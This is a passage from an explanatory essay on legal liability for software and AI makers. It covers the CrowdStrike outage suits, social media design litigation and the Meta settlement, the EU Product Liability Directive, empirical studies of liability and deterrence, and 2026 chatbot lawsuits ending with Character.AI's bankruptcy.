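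Neither case involved software, but the rule protects software developers more than most manufacturers because most programs can cause only financial loss. Musser lists suits that courts did allow, including one over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and another over a computer chip that made a truck stall in an intersection. In both, the code controlled a machine that could hurt someone. States also apply the rule differently. In a consumer suit over the 2013 theft of Target customers' data, a federal judge found that the rule did not clearly bar the claims in six of eleven states.

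The fear of unlimited claims becomes more reasonable as software spreads. A bug in a program that most large companies use can cost them, and everyone who depends on them, billions of dollars in a morning, far more than if only ten shops used it. The spread of software therefore gives courts a better reason to keep the rule, although they adopted it before computers existed.

### Whether code is a product

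*On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* (Lubin, 2025) surveyed all fifty states and found no consistent answer to whether software is a product. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property. Some states define it similarly, while others define it more broadly or not at all. Courts have particular trouble classifying software that customers use over the internet. The Restatement also lets courts treat other things, such as electricity, as products if sellers distribute them much as they distribute tangible goods, so judges have some room to count software as a product.

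Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* gives the usual reasons courts have refused to treat software as a product. Software is intangible, companies often license it instead of selling it, and its failures look more like bad service or a broken contract than a faulty machine. These reasons made more sense when programmers wrote software for one customer at a time. Cronin argued in 1985 that mass-market software had come to resemble ordinary goods because buyers could use it without a technician. By that argument, products liability should have covered software as it spread, but for decades it mostly didn't.

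Treating software as a product would not have helped most victims, because *East River* applies the economic-loss rule to products. The classification matters mainly when code injures someone or damages other property.

### Proving who caused a breach

After a security breach, a victim has to show that the developer's flaw caused the loss, even though a criminal committed the theft and someone else may have made it easier. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) raises the problem of users who fail to install patches. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, released a fix for a serious flaw. The credit bureau Equifax left a system unpatched, and hackers took data on about 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million. The Struts developers paid nothing, and it is hard to argue that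 they should have.

Causation also gets harder to prove as breaches multiply. Suppose thieves open a bank account in a woman's name, and two companies have leaked her details. If the two leaks are equally likely to be the source, she can't show that either company more likely than not caused the theft, so she can lose against both. With ten equally likely leaks, each has a one in ten chance of being the source. An illness, by contrast, becomes easier to trace to a drug as more people take the drug.

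### Section 230

Companies that host other people's posts have a further protection. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened and deleted some posts, as a publisher would. Congress did not want to punish companies for moderating, so under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts.

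Courts soon applied Section 230 to many claims besides defamation. It protects small forums and giant platforms equally, but became far more valuable as platforms grew, because no company could have lawyers check billions of posts.

### What came before mass adoption

| Barrier | In place by | American households with a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Economic-loss rule between strangers | 1927 | None |
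| "As is" license terms | 1981 | Under 8 percent |
| Refusal to apply products liability to software | 1985 | About 8 percent |
| Economic-loss rule for defective products | 1986 | About a tenth |
| Enforcement of license terms inside the box | 1996 | About a third |
| Section 230 | 1996 | About a third |

The need to prove causation is older than the other barriers to liability. The spread of software made several of the barriers more effective, but it did not create any of them, except possibly courts' willingness to enforce license terms, which came as software was entering ordinary homes. Lawmakers left the barriers alone as the country came to depend on software. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to plan the country's cyber defenses, proposed making software sellers liable for known security flaws that they fail to fix. The Biden administration called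 for liability legislation in 2023, but Congress has not passed any.

Musser points out that such proposals, oddly, cover only flaws that an attacker exploits. In 2017 Russian hackers inserted malicious code called NotPetya into the accounting software of a small Ukrainian company, Linkos Group, and caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The proposals would expose a company like Linkos to liability, even though it could hardly have stopped the attack. They would not cover a company that caused the same damage through its own careless mistake, as CrowdStrike did in 2024.

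### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside a customer's operating system to watch for attacks. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Musser puts the total losses at about $10 billion. Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights, says it lost $500 million.

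This looks like an easy case under Learned Hand's test, because either of two precautions would have cost very little compared with the harm. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike could also have sent the update to 1 percent of its customers first. The harder question for Delta is whether tort law allows it to sue over this kind of loss.

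Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Their 2022 contract excludes indirect and consequential damages, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains, and caps what either company can owe. CrowdStrike's lawyer says the company's liability is at most in the single-digit millions of dollars. If the cap were $5 million, CrowdStrike would pay at most 1 percent of the loss Delta claims.

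In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed some of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike and let others proceed. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, she applied the economic-loss rule because two sophisticated companies could have contracted around it. Delta had already withdrawn its claim that CrowdStrike's Falcon software was a defective product.

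Three claims survived. Delta can try to prove gross negligence, which in Georgia means a lack of even slight care. It can also argue that CrowdStrike committed computer trespass by changing Delta's machines without permission and, more narrowly, that CrowdStrike fraudulently promised not to open an unauthorized back door into Delta's systems. Gross negligence could be worth the most, because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse it. The companies were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) reported its results for the quarter ending in April.

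Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike to limit their claims, but a federal judge in Texas, Robert Pitman, dismissed their entire class action in June 2025. He ruled that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempts state laws that affect airlines' services. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* quotes his reasoning that liability would give security companies "an incentive to change their practices and services for airlines specifically." Economists regard creating that incentive as the purpose of tort law, but here it was a reason to reject the claims. The federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld the dismissal on May 20, 2026.

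In filings including *Commitments and Contingencies*, CrowdStrike reported about $196 million in expenses from the outage, after insurance, for July 2024 to April 2026. That total is about 2 percent of the estimated $10 billion loss and includes lawyers' fees and other costs that compensate nobody. CrowdStrike calls the settlements it has offered customers immaterial and expects its insurers to cover all of them.

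Customers' own insurers have paid for some of the rest. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that, according to United, seven of its insurers paid and one withheld a $5 million share. Insurers can raise a customer's premiums after such a loss, which gives the customer a reason to prepare for the next outage but gives CrowdStrike no direct reason to prevent it.

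Polinsky and Shavell would expect customers to punish a company for such a public failure. CrowdStrike's share price fell sharply, it gave customers extra products to keep them, and within weeks it promised to release updates of this kind in stages. But it kept about 97 percent of its existing subscription revenue, and its share price later recovered. The company seems to have adopted this cheap precaution because customers were angry, but the fear of angering them had not been enough to make it do so before the disaster.

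### Attacking the design

The barriers have weakened most for people who blame software for injuries to their health. In mid-2023, the defense lawyer who blogs as Bexis (2023) reported that plaintiffs had not done very well at bringing software under products liability. Less than three years later, a jury held two of the world's largest platforms liable for how they had designed their services.

Plaintiffs got past Section 230 by suing over what the companies had built rather than what users had posted. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat, which offered a filter that displayed a user's speed. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents'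 claim concerned the company's own design and did not depend on any picture a user had posted.

Thousands of families, school districts and states sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, claiming the companies designed their platforms to keep children hooked. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, ruled on the platforms feature by feature. She let families pursue claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and accounts that were hard to delete, comparing these to features of physical products. But she held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and the lack of limits on late-night use, because those claims would have required the companies to change how they published users' posts.

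The first trials took place in 2026. On March 24 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about children's safety, and imposed $375 million in penalties. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a twenty-year-old woman who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

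Six million dollars is trivial to Meta, but thousands of other plaintiffs were waiting with similar evidence. The number of potential claims had made the suits worth funding, and each trial made more of the companies' internal research public. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing from the defense side, describe an influx of similar claims over AI tools, including the suits against chatbot makers.

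### The Meta settlement

In August 2026 California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial before a jury in Oakland. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Of that, $12 billion is guaranteed, about three weeks of Meta's 2025 revenue (Bansal and Hendrix 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The states can spend the money on crisis services, after-school programs, outdoor activities and young people's mental health (Bomey 2026, *Meta agrees to multibillion-dollar settlement over child safety allegations*).

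Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. It will restrict access and notifications at night, limit daily use, hide the number of likes by default, ban filters that imitate some cosmetic procedures, and offer a feed in chronological order. Within a year it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had excluded night limits, among other features, from the families' claims, so the states obtained by agreement something the families could not have won in court under her ruling.

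This is closer to the deterrence economists want than the tobacco settlement was, because it requires Meta to make its product safer. The $12 billion does less, because Meta owes it whatever it does next. The sum can deter future harm only by making Meta and other companies expect similar bills. Individuals and school districts can still sue, which gives Meta a continuing reason to care how its design affects teenagers.

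Meta will pay about $5 billion more and tighten its own restrictions if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent limits and comparable payments. A company that restricts teenagers alone risks losing them to its competitors, so Meta has an obvious interest in binding the others. The condition also gives the states a financial reason to pursue those companies. If the states succeed, night limits could become standard in the industry, and a smaller platform without them would have trouble explaining why.

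Critics doubt that the changes go far enough. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, notes that the agreement leaves infinite scroll in place. Meetali Jain, whose organization Tech Justice Law sues technology companies, thinks the agreement relies too much on parents to supervise their children. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, says that it "addresses but does not solve" serious problems.

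An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents, and Meta will have to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents probably won't see the data. Confidentiality would also weaken deterrence, because a secret report cannot drive customers away from Meta or help the next plaintiff.

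James Steyer, who runs the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, sees the settlement as proof that "the prospect of paying real money works." He also credits pending legislation in California and the evidence emerging at trial, so by his account liability was only part of the pressure. Nobody yet knows whether the changes will improve teenagers' health.

### Europe's new rules

The European Union is removing several of the barriers by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes in a machine or over the internet. Producers are strictly liable for defects and cannot disclaim that liability in license terms. Open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity is exempt.

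The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows to be likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

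These rules could greatly help someone suing over an AI system, since the company holds nearly all the evidence of how it trained and tested the model. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, and that business leaders fear more litigation. Under two other rules, a producer owes no less because a hacker exploited the defect, but it may owe less if the victim was careless, for example by ignoring an update.

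Producers can still use the development-risk defense, which applies when nobody could have discovered the defect, but courts can now consider what people knew for as long as the producer controlled the product. That weakens the defense for a developer that runs a model on its own computers. If researchers discover a dangerous flaw a year after release and the developer leaves the model unchanged, it cannot rely on the flaw having been unknown at release.

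The directive would not have helped Delta, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or lost data that they did not use for work. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that recoverable harm now includes psychological harm, which could matter to users of social media and chatbots. But the directive does not treat information itself as a product, so it is uncertain how far it covers a chatbot's bad advice. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* examines whether the directive covers social media and AI chatbots.

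Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, which covers events up to July 2026, lists only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as having done so, with drafts ready in twelve more countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. A person injured in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the government for failing to act.

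The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for victims who sue over a company's carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A European business that loses money because of a careless AI developer will therefore depend on its contract and on national law, much as Delta does in Georgia.

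## Whether liability changes what companies do

Angry customers and bad publicity pushed CrowdStrike and Meta in the same direction as the lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how much liability contributed to their changes. Economists have tried to isolate its effect by comparing firms, products or states that faced more liability with ones that faced less.

A firm that expects to pay for harm can make its product safer, stop selling it, or raise its price. Taking a dangerous toy off the market protects children, but people can die if a heart valve or vaccine is withdrawn.

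### Safer products

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, measuring each firm's exposure to lawsuits by its spending on liability insurance. Firms with higher liability costs spent more of their revenue on research and development, except at very high levels of liability, where they spent less. For the average firm, liability raised research spending by 15 percent. The effect was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid suits.

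The comparison has a serious weakness. A drug company has more to invent than a furniture company and a greater risk of being sued, so the two kinds of spending could rise together even if neither caused the other. Product research also includes work unrelated to safety, such as making a lawnmower quieter.

Galasso and Luo (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*. They followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020 and counted each firm's applications to the FDA to sell new devices in about 2,000 narrow categories, such as pulmonary valves. They also identified 37 federal proceedings, each grouping many similar suits, in which patients brought 215,483 cases against 16 of the firms. They mainly compared a firm's applications in a category while it faced suits there with its applications in the same category at other times, adjusting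 for changes that affected all firms.

During the suits, a sued firm was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category in a given year. Competitors that had not been sued also applied less often, with a drop about half as large. The suits typically lasted seven years, and applications returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the suits ended. The firms' work in other categories did not decline.

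The devices that firms did introduce seem to have been safer. Those introduced during the suits later drew fewer reports of injuries and deaths, and those introduced afterwards drew fewer still. Serious harm also made up a smaller share of all reported problems. During the suits, the firms filed more patents describing ways to improve safety or prevent failures.

Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients received each device. If doctors used a device less after a lawsuit, injury reports would fall even if the device was no safer. Using the share of reports that were serious partly solves this problem, but doctors may also have stopped giving the device to their sickest patients, who are most likely to be harmed. The study covers what firms did after they were sued, but deterrence also includes the care they take before anyone gets hurt, which is harder to observe.

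The two economists had found signs of that kind of care in an earlier study. When some states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, medical device patents fell in those states relative to others. Doctors may then have had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries, which would have given manufacturers less reason to invent them.

### Useful products that disappear

Vitek made jaw implants that failed in many patients. When it went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Large suppliers then began refusing to sell materials to makers of all kinds of implants, including makers nobody had sued.

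Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, measured the effect on new implants by comparing US patents on implants with US patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers from suppliers outside the United States. Patients' fear of implants is therefore less likely to explain the decline, since it would have hurt both groups of firms.

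In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making. Patents on implants recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not estimate how many injuries patients avoided by receiving fewer new implants, so the figure is not the net cost of the lawsuits.

DuPont's own polymer research did not measurably decline. The company sold to so many industries that losing implant makers cost it little, while the implant makers could hardly do without its polymers. A supplier whose product is used throughout the economy can therefore respond to liability by refusing to sell to one group of customers. Galasso and Luo think AI is a natural setting for this, since large suppliers may sell general-purpose tools to start-ups that would go bankrupt if patients or customers sued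 them. An AI developer might, for example, refuse to let small medical companies build on its model, even if the resulting tools would save lives.

In 1994 pilots were still flying thousands of small private planes from the 1930s and 1940s, and the manufacturers could be sued over all of them. Annual sales of new planes fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame the decline on a 775 percent rise in liability expenses between 1976 and 1986. As new planes became scarce and expensive, pilots kept flying older ones or built their own, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent from 1981 to 2000.

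The estimate of the harm from old planes is more convincing than the explanation of why the fleet aged. Recession and high interest rates also hurt sales in the early 1980s, and buyers could choose from a large stock of used planes, which last for decades. Liability probably accounts for only part of the collapse in sales.

### The 1994 aircraft law

Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars suits against the makers of aircraft that have fewer than 20 seats and are more than 18 years old. About two-thirds of the fleet was already past that age. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok 2008) reports that Cessna and Beech, which had left the market, soon returned. It also cites a government finding that suits against a typical manufacturer had fallen from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

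Helland and Tabarrok tested whether owners become more careful when they can no longer sue. They combined the federal aircraft registry with accident records from 1982 to 2003 and followed a sample of 20,000 planes. After the 1994 law passed, planes over 18 years old became about 11 percent less likely to have an accident, relative to younger planes. A second comparison used only planes that turned 18 after 1994, and the drop was almost identical. When Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared. The reduction is about 13.6 percent in the final version of the research, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok.

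Pilots seem to have changed how they flew. The share of hours they flew at night, when crashes are more often fatal, fell by about two-thirds from a low level, and owners retired old planes sooner. Total flying hours may also have fallen, but the data on them were too rough to tell.

This is strong evidence that removing liability can make users more careful, but it is almost no evidence about how manufacturers respond. Every plane that lost its coverage by 2003 had left the factory by 1985, long before the law, so its maker could no longer change the design. A plane delivered in 1995 would not lose its coverage until 2013, a decade after the data end. If manufacturers now care less about how their planes hold up after 18 years, the resulting accidents would be too recent for this study to include.

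The result also depends on how much the pilot can control the risk. A pilot who cannot sue can avoid flying at night, but a person living under the flight path can do very little.

### Prices and accidental deaths

Liability raised the price of cigarettes, which probably saved lives, but it also raised the price of vaccines, which put children at risk. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, argue that lawsuits often raise the price of things that prevent deaths, such as medicines, safety equipment and emergency care. If they are right, limiting lawsuits could reduce accidents even if it also makes some firms less careful.

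Rubin and Shepherd compared accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle deaths, in all U.S. states from 1981 to 2000. Many states capped damages for pain and suffering, made punitive damages harder to win, or limited manufacturers' liability during those years. The study tested whether death rates changed more in these states than elsewhere, after allowing for income, age, alcohol consumption and the supply of hospital beds. Rubin and Shepherd estimate that all the reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Limits on product liability account for about 16,800 of these, a reduction of 3.8 percent in the states that adopted them. Some reforms had the opposite effect. Deaths rose by 4.7 percent where courts subtracted the victim's own insurance payments from damages, which can leave the injurer owing nothing.

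The advocacy group Public Citizen dismissed an early draft of Rubin and Shepherd's paper as junk science in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths Relies* (2005). Public Citizen campaigns against limits on lawsuits, but Rubin and Shepherd's own checks also cast doubt on the effect of product liability reform. The effect shrinks to almost zero when they allow each state's death rate to follow its own long-run trend. Deaths may already have been falling faster in the states that passed these laws.

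Comparisons between states are also badly suited to detecting whether liability leads to safer designs. If a state with 5 percent of a ladder company's customers cuts the company's liability there by half, its total liability falls by only 2.5 percent, which gives it little reason to redesign the ladder. If the company did switch to cheaper rungs, it would probably do so in every state, so deaths would rise everywhere and the comparison would show no difference. Rubin and Shepherd concede that their method misses reforms with national effects. Their results are therefore mostly about local services such as medical care, or about how careful victims are.

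Rubin and Shepherd's (2006) study of road deaths, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, adds to the doubts. They estimate that the same kinds of reform led to about 7,500 more deaths. But subtracting insurance payments from damages was associated with fewer road deaths and more deaths in other accidents. This difference is hard to explain, so some of the estimates may reflect chance.

Limiting joint and several liability might reduce deaths by making defendants more careful. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of several wrongdoers, usually the richest, so the others may expect to pay nothing. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found that accidental deaths fell after states limited the rule. They think potential defendants took more care once each expected to pay its own share. But Rubin and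 Shepherd found no clear effect from the same reform. If Carvell and colleagues are right, the care defendants take can depend as much on who pays as on the size of the award.

### Lawsuits as a source of information

Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after the engine of her Chevrolet Cobalt shut off while she was driving. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer compared her ignition switch with a newer one and found that General Motors had changed the part without changing its number. The company began recalling cars in February 2014 and eventually paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over faulty switches. Galasso and Luo's implant study links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The Meltons' claim was tiny by comparison, but it led to the discovery of a defect that regulators had missed.

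Ramakrishnan cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds's 2016 article on car recalls as evidence that private suits sometimes start recalls directly. Reynolds thinks the risk-utility test helps, because plaintiffs usually have to hire an engineer to examine the car. His evidence concerns recalls, not accident rates. Recalls repair defects in cars already on the road, so his evidence doesn't show how much the prospect of a suit makes companies design the next car more carefully.

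Ramakrishnan also cites the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who reports that several studies found that the reputational risk of litigation deters companies more than the money they might lose. One of these studies concerns criminal fraud. Customers have more reason to leave a company that cheats people like them than one whose product injures strangers, so the finding may not extend to harm to third parties, for whom tort law matters most.

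Studies of medical devices offer some evidence that publicity matters. In Galasso and Luo's device study, companies that won in court slowed their introduction of new devices about as much as companies that lost. This suggests that damages were not the main cause, but few companies lost, so the study could have missed a real difference. In other work, Galasso and Luo found that after the press reported radiation accidents with CT scanners, the whole industry developed more features to reduce radiation, without companies having to lose a lawsuit first.

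Publicity also affects whether people sue. The FDA normally publishes the reports it receives of problems with medical devices, and plaintiffs' lawyers search them for clients. From 1999 to 2019, it let some manufacturers file summaries in a separate database that it kept from the public. The database held 5.8 million reports by the time the program ended. Galasso and Luo found that suits became more likely as public reports increased, but not as hidden reports did. So the extra evidence that comes with more users strengthens liability only if lawyers can find it.

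Courts reveal less about companies' conduct than they could. Nearly 96 percent of the cases in federal proceedings that group similar suits end in dismissal or settlement, and a settlement can keep a company's documents out of public view. Some scholars prefer negligence to strict liability because it forces plaintiffs to investigate how the company made its decisions. Ramakrishnan sees merit in this argument but doubts that it is fair to make an injured person pay for an investigation so that the public can learn from it. He also expects plaintiffs to investigate even under strict liability, since juries award more when a company behaved badly. The family of Adam Raine, for example, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

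### The incentive not to investigate

The same documents that inform the public can be used against the company that wrote them. A test that reveals a danger can help a victim prove what caused her injury, and it can also prove that the company knew of the danger, which opens the way to punitive damages. A company that never ran the test avoids both problems, though a jury may hold its ignorance against it.

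Suppose a new product has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that would do $100 million of harm. A $500,000 test would certainly find the flaw, and a $2 million repair would prevent half of the harm. Without a test, victims would struggle to prove their cases, and the company would pay for 20 percent of the harm. If victims obtained the test results, it would pay for 60 percent.

| Expected cost, in millions of dollars | No test | Test, results stay private | Test, plaintiffs get the results |
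|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and repair | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Harm to the public | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Company's payments for harm | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Company's total cost | 2 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Testing is worthwhile for society because it costs $700,000 on average, including the repair, and prevents $5 million of harm. The company would run the test if the results stayed private, but not if plaintiffs could use them. Keeping all test results secret would solve this problem by making it harder for victims to prove their claims, but that would also give the company less reason to be careful in other ways.

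Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for frontier AI. Regulators require drug and car companies to test their products or report defects, but AI developers face much weaker requirements. The developers also employ many of the people who understand the technology best, so the public depends on them to look for dangers. He adds that liability could affect how a developer releases a model. If customers use the model on the developer's computers, the developer can keep records that might help victims trace an attack. If anyone can download the model, there may be no such records, which gives the developer a perverse reason to choose this riskier kind of release. Under negligence, the developer would have to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury would call the release careless, a risk it would not face under strict liability.

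The device study contains some evidence that manufacturers hold back new designs during lawsuits for fear of creating evidence. Lawyers advise manufacturers to be cautious about redesigning a product during a suit, because the plaintiff may treat the change as an admission that the old design was bad. Federal courts bar that use of a redesign but allow others, such as proving that a safer design was feasible, and state rules vary. Galasso and Luo found that firms waited until the suits ended to resume introducing devices, whether the suits were short or long. If the firms had only needed time to develop something safer, they would probably have resumed during the longer suits. People in the industry also told Galasso and Luo that they worried redesigns would be used as evidence.

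Legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone after failing to investigate the danger or hire independent evaluators, as Ramakrishnan suggests. In the example above, the company would run the test if skipping it raised its payments by 85 percent. But courts would have to know which tests a company should have run, which is hardest for new kinds of danger. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and give outsiders the power to check.

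### How a study could measure spread

None of these studies measures how deterrence varies with a product's spread. Viscusi and Moore found that the effect of liability reverses when its cost is high, but they did not measure how many people used a product. Galasso and Luo could not find sales figures for most devices and years. The closest evidence is in an earlier paper by Helland and Tabarrok (2006), who found that a plane's accident risk falls as more planes in the same group lose their liability coverage, possibly because pilots who fly similar planes learn safer habits from one another. This finding is about users, so it does not show whether manufacturers of popular planes respond differently to the threat of a suit.

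A better study would compare the effects of one legal change on common and uncommon products. A suitable change came in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), when the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts most state claims against devices that have passed the FDA's full review. Devices that the FDA clears because they resemble existing ones remained open to suits. Galasso and Luo confirmed that, after the ruling, suits over fully reviewed devices fell relative to suits over other high-risk devices.

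Researchers could divide both kinds of device by how many patients had received them before 2008, then compare injury rates several years before and after the ruling, allowing time for new designs. Invented numbers show how to read the results:

| Devices | Injuries per 10,000 patients, before | Injuries per 10,000 patients, after |
|---|---|---|
| Lost liability, few patients | 20 | 22 |
| Lost liability, many patients | 20 | 28 |
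| Kept liability, few patients | 20 | 18 |
| Kept liability, many patients | 20 | 18 |

Among devices that kept their liability, injuries fell by 2 per 10,000 patients, which is roughly what would have happened to the other devices without the ruling. Relative to that change, the little-used devices that lost liability did worse by 4 injuries per 10,000 patients and the widely used ones by 10. This pattern would mean that liability had protected patients more when a device was common. If the little-used devices had done worse than the widely used ones, that would support the view that deterrence weakens as a technology spreads.

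The data would be hard to collect, although national registries in countries such as Sweden and Australia could supply the missing patient counts for some devices, because they record which hip and knee implants surgeons use and which later need replacing. Popular devices also tend to be older and to come from larger companies, so the study would need to compare devices of similar age from companies of similar size. Serious litigation is also rare. Patients brought mass suits in only 28 of the roughly 2,000 categories that Galasso and Luo examined, so a few notorious devices could determine the result.

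Europe's new product liability directive could allow a similar study of software, because it gives new rights to consumers but not to businesses. Researchers could compare consumer programs with business programs, and programs that have millions of users with programs that have a few thousand. Comparing countries would be less useful, because a company that sells the same program everywhere will often improve it everywhere.

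## AI developers in court and in Congress in 2026

Such a study would need years of data, but chatbots already give a rough picture of liability while use is growing. OpenAI had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents became the first people to sue it over a death, and it reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Its user base had less than doubled, but by the end of October it faced well over a dozen private suits, and by mid-November at least eleven states had also sued it.

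### The ruling that treated a chatbot as a product

The litigation began with a much smaller company, Character.AI. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat them as speech at that stage of the case. She also accepted that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. Garcia could therefore sue over Character.AI's failure to check users' ages or let them filter out indecent material, but she would have had more trouble suing over a harmful idea that a character had expressed. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had drawn a similar line for social media in 2023, but it is harder to apply to chatbots, because people use them for their words.

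Conway also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, which Garcia accused of contributing technology to the app. DuPont had faced the same kind of claim over the polymer in Vitek's jaw implants.

Other judges do not have to follow the ruling, which Conway made before hearing any evidence. It also did not address Section 230, because Character.AI had not relied on that law. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

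### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had left it short of cash.

Computing and pay alone would probably have bankrupted Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay from January to August 2026. That is about $9.5 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month, before any legal fees. The lawsuits may still have hurt it indirectly, since it had closed its main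 service to teenagers in 2025, and investors are wary of a company that owes unknown sums to injured people.

At a bankruptcy auction in December, an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's platform with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won a license to some of the technology for $20 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The Smirks and Pangs bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

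The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the judge agrees, the new owner will be liable for what the chatbots do after the sale, but generally not for what they did before it. People with older claims will then have to seek payment from the sale proceeds of $44.7 million in cash.

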